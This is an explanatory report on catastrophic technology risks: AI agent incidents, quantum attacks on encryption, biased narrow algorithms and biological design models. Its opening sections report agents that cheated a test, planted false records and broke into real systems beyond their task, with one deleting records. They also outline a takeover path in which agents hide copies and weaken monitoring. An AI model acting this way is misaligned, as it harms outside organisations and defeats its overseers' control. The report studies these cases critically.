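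Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, studied the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that most of the attackers wanted to learn how the test was scored. These agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but expected the scoring software to check how they had got them. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scoring, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, but both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

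Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but most of those with doubts carried on. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. About 7% of the records they examined contained false entries that agents had planted while testing ways to fool the scorer. Signs of agents trying to deceive people were rare and weak.

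These findings about motive are less certain than the basic facts. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could redact their report. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

### Anthropic's four incidents

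OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to check their own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. A wider search found a fourth case, from January. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an outside supplier's configuration error had left it connected.

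| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled its fictional target's, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
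| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided that it was in a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no sign that the models had coordinated, hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond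 the exercise.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so the 30% may exaggerate the danger. The configuration error can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

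### Reckless pursuit of a task, not lasting hostility

The incidents are evidence for several premises about loss of control. Agents worked for days with little supervision, cheated in ways their developers didn't intend, sought access because it was useful, and got past barriers meant to contain them. Anthropic also reports that monitoring gets harder as models advance.

They are not evidence that the models had lasting hostile aims. The agents were trying to finish the tasks people had given them, and OpenAI regained control by stopping the runs. This fits what Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, had written in April in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). He thought that models often failed to do what they were supposed to, but weren't plotting against people or especially inclined to seek power. He expected that more serious misalignment was most likely to emerge in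 large groups of agents running for a long time.

The Hugging Face agents came closest to having broader aims when they worked for the group. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, and some began collecting access and passwords for general use. But this cooperation came from their shared goal of passing the test, and there is no sign that they planned to harm people.

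But a system can be dangerous without being hostile. Forlini raises the possibility of a similar attack on a hospital, which could harm patients even if the agent were only trying to get a good score. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes how such behaviour could lead to a takeover. Agents would first keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. They would then weaken the company's monitoring and influence the training of more capable successors, while the company handed over more of its work to them. Eventually they would control the company's AI development, and governments and armies might depend on the results.

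Cotra expected in August that agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. The later steps depend on agents deceiving people over a long period, and Cotra admits that the July agents were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky". The path is plausible, but the incident is much better evidence that agents can cooperate and break into systems than that they would try to carry out such a plan.

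### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the International AI Safety Report, set out the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes could do serious harm, which would give people time to find faults and write rules.

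They also argue that engineers can control AI as they control other machines, with limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-outs, so safety doesn't depend on giving AI the right values. They expect that an agent would have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, which would expose reckless behaviour. They favour defending against misuse at the point of attack. A model can't detect from a request for a marketing email whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email filter can still catch the fraud. They warn that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would itself concentrate power.

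Much of the evidence supports them. Models that do very well on tests still fail at whole jobs, and the effect on employment and GDP has been small. Ordinary safeguards would also have helped a lot in July. OpenAI found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT can make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet.

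However, safeguards protect people only if companies use them, and OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to this test. Some safeguards also fail against more capable models. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Slow adoption doesn't help much either when the danger arises inside the company that builds the model. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, and AI companies are among the fastest to hand work over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing for hospitals and banks than for AI companies.

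### Nielsen's argument about power

Nielsen thinks the sceptics' best objection is a similar one, that people mostly allow new technology and fix problems as they appear, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer. He agrees that this usually works, and expects it to work for AI in the short term. But this approach requires AI's abilities to grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman, speaking as an expert, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

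Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power superhuman AI would give to people or machines, not whether a machine escapes control. Deep knowledge of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped produce modern medicine, computer chips and nuclear weapons. A system that greatly speeds up science might find a cheap way to kill most of humanity, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin". This existential risk would remain even if rogue machines were implausible.

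Nielsen's view of alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, is more controversial. He argues that by making AI easier to sell, this work may bring dangerous abilities sooner without making the world better at withstanding them. Readers of the talk on an online forum objected that a well-aligned system could refuse to develop technology that institutions can't handle. That would help if every powerful system refused, but Nielsen doubts that armies and open-source developers would all accept such a rule.

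The argument depends on whether anyone will build AI that far exceeds human ability and whether a cheap recipe for ruin exists. Nobody knows either, though Nielsen says that no such recipe is known so far. If both turn out to be true, safety would require not only perfectly obedient AI but also controls outside the AI industry, such as restricting the equipment that makes genetic material and screening orders for that material.

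## The risk from quantum computing

Nobody knows how much computation AGI would need, but engineers can estimate how many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, it would take to break today's encryption. Since 2019, their lowest detailed estimates for one common type of key have fallen from 20 million qubits to about 23,000. No machine comes close to that yet, and replacement encryption exists. The main worries are that organisations will install it too late and that spies are already recording messages to decrypt later.

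### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of the two, which physicists describe with two numbers called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude. Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, one for every string of ten 0s and 1s, and 300 qubits have more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

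Measuring a quantum computer's state returns only one string. If every string were equally likely, the result would be a random guess, so the common popular description of a quantum computer as trying every answer at once is misleading. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel out as well as add up. A useful quantum algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other.

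Quantum computers are known to offer a huge speedup only for problems with the right mathematical structure, such as a hidden repeating pattern. For a search without structure, they need roughly the square root of the number of steps an ordinary computer takes. Guessing a 128-bit secret key would still take about 2^64 sequential steps, so encryption in which both sides share a secret key is fairly safe. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Before we start on quantum*, warns against treating the technology as either magic or a fraud. He lists its main known uses as simulating physics and chemistry, breaking much of today's encryption, and eventually some modest help with optimisation and machine learning.

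### Shor's algorithm, worked for 15

Quantum computing puts public-key encryption at risk. In this kind of encryption, anyone can lock a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. In the RSA system, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. For RSA-2048, that product has 617 digits, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes in a reasonable time. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find them in a reasonable time by turning factoring into a search for a period, the number of steps after which a pattern repeats.

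To factor 15, pick a smaller number, such as 7. Multiply by 7 again and again, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7, 4, 13, 1 again, so the period is 4. This means that 7^4 − 1 is divisible by 15. It can also be split in two:

7^4 − 1 = (7^2 − 1) × (7^2 + 1) = 48 × 50

Fifteen divides the product of 48 and 50 but neither number alone, so each must share a factor with 15. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5. An ordinary computer can do this last step quickly even for enormous numbers.

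Some starting numbers fail. The powers of 14 leave remainders of 14, 1, 14, 1 when divided by 15, so the period is 2 and the two parts are 13 and 15. These don't separate the factors of 15, because 13 is divisible by neither 3 nor 5 and 15 is divisible by both. An odd period also fails, because half of it isn't a whole number. But at least half of all starting numbers work. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof of this in its introduction to the method.

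Only finding the period requires a quantum computer. Anyone can list the remainders for 15, but for a 617-digit number the period may be hundreds of digits long. For 15, a quantum computer can use eight qubits to hold a combination of all the exponents from 0 to 255, and compute the remainder for each. The quantum Fourier transform then makes the amplitudes cancel everywhere except at 0, 64, 128 and 192, the multiples of 256 ÷ 4. A measurement of 64 gives 64/256, or 1/4, and the denominator is the period. A measurement of 192 gives 3/4 and the same period. The other two results don't reveal it, so the machine has to run about twice on average.

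A variant of the algorithm finds the private key behind an elliptic-curve public key, the other common type. These keys are usually 256 bits long, much shorter than RSA keys with the same level of security, which makes them easier for a quantum computer to break.

### Physical and error-corrected qubits

A physical qubit is a piece of hardware, such as a tiny superconducting circuit or a single atom. Good ones make an error about once in every thousand operations. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that breaking one RSA-2048 key takes 6.5 billion logic operations of the most resource-intensive type, so a machine without error correction would fail almost at once.

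Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit across many physical ones. The machine keeps comparing groups of them, which reveals errors without revealing the information itself. Gidney's design shows how many physical qubits this takes:

| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Working storage | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
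| Computing area | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Whole machine | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

Gidney rounds this up to a million to leave some slack. Each run takes about 12 hours, and the method needs about nine runs on average, so breaking a key takes around five days.

### From 20 million qubits to 23,000

Six years earlier, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) had put the requirement at 20 million qubits. Both estimates assume a square grid of superconducting qubits, an error rate of 0.1%, and a round of error checks every microsecond. The estimate therefore fell because of better algorithms and error correction, not more optimistic assumptions about hardware.

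The reduction in qubits also came from accepting a slower attack. Twenty million qubits working for eight hours is 6.7 million qubit-days, and 900,000 working for five days is about 4.5 million. Total qubit-days fell by only a third, while the machine became about twenty times smaller. A smaller machine still helps an attacker greatly, because building it is the hard part. Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware.

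In October 2026, Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work at the French company Alice & Bob, changed those assumptions and estimated 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Alice & Bob builds "cat" qubits, named after Schrödinger's cat. Qubits are prone to two errors, bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the sign of an amplitude. Adding photons to a cat qubit makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips are rare enough, the machine needs to correct only phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits.

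The headline estimate of 22,593 qubits running for nearly eight hours assumes that each qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips on average. The interval must be this long because the run adds up to about 20 years of qubit time, so even then a flip would occur somewhere in almost one run in five. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that this is far beyond anything yet measured. If a qubit lasted only an hour between flips, they estimate the machine would need an extra layer of correction and about 45,000 qubits. The result is a good reason to take cat qubits seriously, but it comes from a company that makes them and depends on hardware that nobody has built.

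Some low estimates of the number of qubits needed are not credible. In March 2026, news sites spread a claim that a new algorithm could break RSA-2048 with 5,000 qubits. Aaronson pointed out that the algorithm first requires an ordinary computer to calculate an exponentially long list of remainders, which removes the whole advantage of using a quantum computer.

### Estimates for elliptic-curve keys

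Four designs published in 2026 estimate what a quantum computer would need to break 256-bit elliptic-curve keys. In March, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that it would take fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits, nearly twenty times fewer than earlier estimates. The same month, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), from the company Oratomic, gave an estimate for machines that hold single atoms in place with light. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes an IonQ design that uses charged atoms.

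| Design | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | Superconducting circuits | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Oratomic | Neutral atoms | 26,000 | A few days |
| IonQ | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | 29,588 | About an hour |

By IonQ's less cautious calculation, its machine would find the key in about 63% of attempts, so five machines working in parallel would have about a 99% chance of finding it (1 − 0.37^5). IonQ's design assumes errors are ten times rarer than in the superconducting design.

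Babbush and colleagues, mostly at Google, decided that publishing the details of such attacks was no longer prudent. They instead released a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they have a working circuit of the stated size without revealing the circuit. The secrecy didn't achieve much, because by June other researchers had openly published a construction that needs comparable resources, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

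### Existing machines and the doubts about them

Current machines have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits according to that introduction, but the most advanced processors have a few hundred at most according to Oratomic's paper. The figures probably differ because of which devices count as advanced, since a chip with many unreliable qubits can do less than one with fewer, more reliable qubits. By either count, the smallest designs for breaking keys need roughly ten to a hundred times as many qubits as today's machines have.

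The accuracy of quantum computers has improved faster than their size. In 2025, several kinds of hardware exceeded 99.9% accuracy on two-qubit operations, which Aaronson describes as at or above the threshold where error correction can work. That matches the 0.1% error rate in Gidney's estimate, though engineers would have to maintain it across nearly a million qubits.

Defective qubits could make this harder. Gidney's estimate assumes that every qubit in the grid works equally well, but real chips contain some that are dead or unusually noisy. If one qubit in a thousand were defective, the error correction on a chip of 900,000 would have to work around 900 defective qubits. The slack in Gidney's estimate might cover part of this overhead.

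Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, doubts the whole project, objecting that quantum computers do nothing useful yet and have never factored a number larger than 15. Aaronson thinks this is the wrong test, because factoring slightly larger numbers with tricks would show little, while a machine with working error correction could factor much larger ones fairly soon. He compares the objection to dismissing the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it hadn't produced even a small nuclear explosion.

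The comparison explains why the record has stayed low, but it also means that a higher record may not give much warning. Pappalardo and colleagues propose an intermediate test, breaking an obsolete type of 512-bit key, which they estimate would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. A machine that passed this test would need only about 3.4 times as many qubits to break RSA-2048, though they would also have to be far more stable.

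### The warning about 2029

In April 2026, Aaronson's *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* reported that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction expected a code-breaking quantum computer to be possible by around 2029. Aaronson urged readers to switch to quantum-resistant encryption, but added that these experts might be too optimistic and that he was "not a timing guy". In November 2025, he had said that near-certainty about such a machine within three to five years was unwarranted.

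Other experts' expectations vary. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) recalls estimating in 2023 a 50% chance that a secret machine would break RSA-2048 by 2029 and a 50% chance that a public one would by 2032. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) doubts that a useful machine will exist anywhere near 2029. He still supports Google's decision to switch its systems to new encryption by then, because the ability to change encryption quickly is valuable anyway.

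### What an attacker could do

A spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer able to break the encryption exists. This is the only part of the harm that may already be under way, and upgrading the encryption later can't protect traffic that has already been recorded. Diplomatic messages, medical records and the names of informants can stay sensitive for decades.

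Forged signatures could do wider damage. A digital signature proves that a message or file comes from the holder of a private key. Babbush and colleagues note that elliptic-curve signatures protect software updates, operating system start-up, electronic passports and remote access to cloud servers. An attacker who found a software company's signing key could distribute malware that computers would accept as a genuine update.

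Early machines would be so slow that attackers would have to choose their targets. At 3.14 days per key, the cat-qubit machine could break about 116 RSA-2048 keys a year. At an hour each, it could break around 8,500 elliptic-curve keys a year, but billions of web connections each create a fresh key. Reading everyone's old traffic would therefore be impractical at first. A signing key is a much better target, because breaking one lets the attacker forge any number of updates until the owner replaces it.

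Cryptocurrencies are unusually exposed because a forged signature is enough to move the money and no bank can reverse the payment. A quantum computer that takes days to find a private key could steal only from accounts whose public keys have been visible for a long time. One that takes minutes could also intercept a Bitcoin payment, find the key and redirect the money before the network records it. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoin are vulnerable, worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Their owners may have died or lost their keys, in which case nobody can move the coins to safety. One proposal is to destroy the coins, and another is to license companies to recover them.

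### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for deciding when to worry. Let *x* be the number of years information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until a code-breaking machine exists. There is a problem if:

x + y > z

Suppose an organisation starts at the end of 2026 and needs seven years to replace its encryption. The table shows how late or early it would be, depending on when the machine arrives. A website login needs protection only when it is used, so *x* is zero.

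| What needs protecting | Years of secrecy | Machine in 2029 | Machine in 2035 | Machine in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website logins | 0 | 4 years late | 2 years early | 12 years early |
| Payment card details | 4 | 8 years late | 2 years late | 8 years early |
| Medical records | 25 | 29 years late | 23 years late | 13 years late |

A hospital on this schedule would send its last vulnerable record at the end of 2033. That record should stay secret until 2058, but a machine built in 2035 could expose it 23 years early. If the hospital finished in two years instead of seven, its last vulnerable record could still be exposed 18 years early, but it would send far fewer of them. For such records, waiting for more certainty about the machine is a mistake even if the machine is nearly twenty years away.

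The inequality doesn't measure how likely a loss is. A loss also requires that someone has recorded the traffic and that the data is worth the computing time needed to decrypt it. The inequality therefore matters more for embassies and hospitals than for a shop whose customers' card numbers will soon expire.

### Replacing the encryption

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems for which nobody knows a practical quantum attack. Most of it uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In one lattice problem, the goal is to find secret numbers from many equations, such as 3a + 5b ≈ 12, where each right-hand side is slightly wrong. You could find the numbers with school algebra if the equations were exact, but the small errors make the problem extremely hard when there are hundreds of unknowns.

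The US standards agency NIST published its first full set of post-quantum standards in 2024. Its draft transition plan, released the same year, would discourage use of the vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. Gidney supports those dates. He did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also chose 2035 as its final date, with the most important systems to move by 2031. Google moved its target to 2029 after two new papers on quantum attacks, according to Deeplinks' *Yikes, Encryption's Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026).

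Migration has gone furthest in protecting new web traffic from later decryption, because a few companies control most browsers and large servers. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the web, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic on its network used post-quantum key exchange. Signatures are harder to replace. A common post-quantum signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve one, and every device that checks signatures needs new software. The larger size is a particular problem for Bitcoin, whose users have split over earlier proposals that needed more bandwidth. Some smaller blockchains already rely entirely on post-quantum methods. In a comment on Aaronson's April post, Gidney complained that companies were still launching products with vulnerable encryption.

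### How AI is changing the research

Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that in November 2026, Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a theoretical quantum attack that weakens two post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. The standards use lattices with extra structure, which keeps the keys small but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking in 2022 why NIST didn't accept larger keys in return for a less structured problem, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him.

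The attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For example, for a problem of size 1,000, a method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^301 steps, while one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs about 10^30. Even the second would take trillions of years on a machine doing a billion steps a second. Aaronson expects the attack to be impractical even on a large quantum computer, but warns that researchers often improve such methods.

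He is also reassured that systems now in use combine lattice encryption with an older method, so an attacker must break both. This protects people if somebody finds a way to break lattice encryption with an ordinary computer. It gives little protection against a quantum attacker, because a machine that could run the new attack could probably also break the older method with Shor's algorithm.

Organisations should still migrate, because Shor's algorithm would break RSA on a machine that engineers can already describe in detail, while the lattice attack remains impractical. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move after the findings. But some organisations may have to migrate twice, first to the current standards and later to lattices with less structure or to another method. For them,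 AI would have lengthened the migration time, which Mosca calls *y*.

There is less evidence that AI is speeding up the development of quantum computers. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote computer-checked proofs about attacks on RSA-2048 and a standard elliptic curve, including the resources those attacks need. The proofs make the resource estimates more trustworthy but don't reduce the resources needed. Pappalardo and colleagues used Claude to review their text and code, rewrite some sections and draw figures, which is useful but ordinary help. An AI that greatly improved the design of qubits would matter more, since hardware is now the main obstacle.

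### Whether quantum computing is more dangerous than AI

In 2022, Vivek Wadhwa and Mauritz Kop argued in *Foreign Policy* that quantum computing is even more dangerous than AI, and that governments should regulate it before they repeat the mistakes they made with AI. Wadhwa had made a similar claim in the *Washington Post* four years earlier. Aaronson (2018), in *Review of Vivek Wadhwa's Washington Post column on quantum computing*, criticised that column for using finding a travelling salesman's shortest route as its main example of a problem that quantum computers solve quickly. No known quantum algorithm solves that problem quickly in general.

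That error matters to the comparison because a machine that could rapidly solve any hard problem might transform weapons design, finance and AI all at once. Quantum computers' known large advantages are confined to a few kinds of problem, so the case for extreme danger rests mostly on broken encryption. That could be very damaging, and Wadhwa and Kop were right that governments need to act before a machine capable of it exists. But vulnerable encryption can be replaced without anyone having to stop building quantum computers. No comparable replacement would protect people from an AI system that pursues the wrong goals, although the priority each risk deserves also depends on how likely it is.

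Another argument from 2022 is that quantum computing, even if harmless by itself, could increase existential risk by making other technologies more dangerous. The other major use of quantum computers is simulating molecules and materials, and better simulation could speed up chemistry, including the design of new weapons.

The first step is sound, since quantum computers are best suited to simulation. The later steps need evidence that attackers are limited by inaccurate simulation. In 2022, researchers at a small drug company reported that ordinary AI software had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. Ideas for poisons were evidently plentiful even then, but making and spreading them still took materials and laboratory skill, which a quantum computer doesn't supply. Simulation could also help chemists find medicines and protective materials. The amplifier argument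 would be much stronger if someone identified a catastrophic weapon whose development depended on a calculation that only a quantum computer could do.

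## The risk from narrow systems

Narrow, single-task AI systems are already used in hospitals, on social media and in wars, whereas nobody has yet built a code-breaking quantum computer. These systems can do harm without general flexibility. American hospitals chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that only predicted medical costs. Its predictions were accurate, but it passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected.

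### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra attention to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so software scores each patient's risk, and patients with the highest scores get priority. One such algorithm directed preventive care for 70 million chronically ill patients a year, according to NCQA's *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*.

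In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the scores with the actual health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among those with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

The bias came from using cost as a stand-in for need, even though the algorithm didn't use race. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $7,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, it gives more care to the first person, who was already getting more. In the US, Black patients are more often in the second person's situation.

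To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy (NIHCM, a health research foundation, describes the method). This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The audit covered one algorithm at one medical centre, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias, with 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The bias is therefore well established, but its effect on health is much less certain, because the audit counted how many patients missed out on help, not how many of them became sicker or died.

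Correcting the scores is easy, but it can't give patients the care they already missed. HealthExec reports that Obermeyer's team cut the bias by 84% by retraining the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost. Spotting the problem doesn't take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that picked out the biased target from the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

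The fault lasted because nobody was looking for it. Obermeyer has pointed out that the manufacturer, the hospitals, the doctors and the patients all missed it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have revealed it, because the algorithm predicted costs well. More data might not have helped. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that when an algorithm predicts a stand-in for what it is meant to measure, extra inputs can make it worse at its real purpose. For example, people who live far from a hospital may cost less because they go less often, so a score that includes distance would lower their ranking however ill they are.

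A 2024 US regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires health-care providers to look for decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce any resulting discrimination. The 2019 algorithm did not use race, so the rule would cover it only because of its other inputs. A court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but the rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

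In July 2026, however, the US Department of Health and Human Services ended "disparate-impact liability" under its main race discrimination regulation (HHS (2026)). The regulation had covered practices with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers. The cost algorithm had a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory purpose. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the department's technology office (ONC) has also proposed dropping its requirement for AI "model cards", which describe how a tool was built and tested. Providers now have less legal reason to use the technical remedy, although it has improved since 2019.

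### What feed ranking does to political attitudes

A social media feed ranks posts largely by how likely a user is to click, share or keep watching. Critics worry that this favours anger and extreme views. The effect is hard to measure by observation because people with strong opinions also follow different accounts, so the best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign users to different feeds.

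*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023. The researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to spend seven weeks on either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with similar users who kept their old feed.

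| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and some users began following conservative activists. When a user switches the algorithm off, those accounts stay in the feed. This may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect.

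Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed which party people identified with or how hostile they were to the other side. The results for switching it on come from about 1,200 people who had chosen a chronological feed and may react differently from other users. An effect of this size on opinions about current events is plausible and politically important, but it is not evidence that the algorithm changed anyone's vote.

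Other ways of ranking posts can affect hostility between parties. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. After a week with far fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic views, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. After a week with more such posts, participants felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true gain in warmth could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4 degrees.

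A larger trial found a similar effect over a longer time. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the rankings offset roughly two and a half years of growth. The trial found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

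The harm to any one person is therefore small, though it may matter when a platform applies the same ranking to hundreds of millions of people. A company can change the ranking in a day, but Gauthier's results suggest that the old ranking's effects can persist after the change. This is a weakness of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. By the time a user chooses that feed, the algorithm may already have influenced whom they follow.

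Better rankings exist, but companies may not want to use them. In Stray's trial, people spent slightly more time on X and slightly less on Facebook and Reddit, and reported somewhat worse experiences. A platform that earns money from attention could adopt some of these rankings at little cost, but it has no strong reason to.

### Models that design proteins and genomes

Biological design models propose a sequence that should have a desired shape or function, whereas AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape. Researchers use them to design medicines, enzymes and vaccines. Some of these models are built like language models but learn from DNA and predict the next letter of a genome.

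In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using such models to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses can't infect people and might help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The scientists started from a very simple and well-studied virus, and the models' developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data.

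Six months earlier, the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that existing tools could design relatively simple things such as toxins, but not a new self-replicating virus. The bacterial viruses weaken the second conclusion, though a variation on a known virus is much easier to design than a new kind. The Academies' other main point, that a design has to be made, tested and usually corrected in a laboratory, still holds.

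The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued in 2023 that language models and biological design tools create different dangers. A language model can explain known methods to a novice, which increases the number of people who could cause harm. A design tool is most useful to experts, and could increase the worst harm they can cause. Official assessments have found more evidence of the first danger than of the second, partly because testing whether a design tool could produce a worse pathogen would itself be dangerous.

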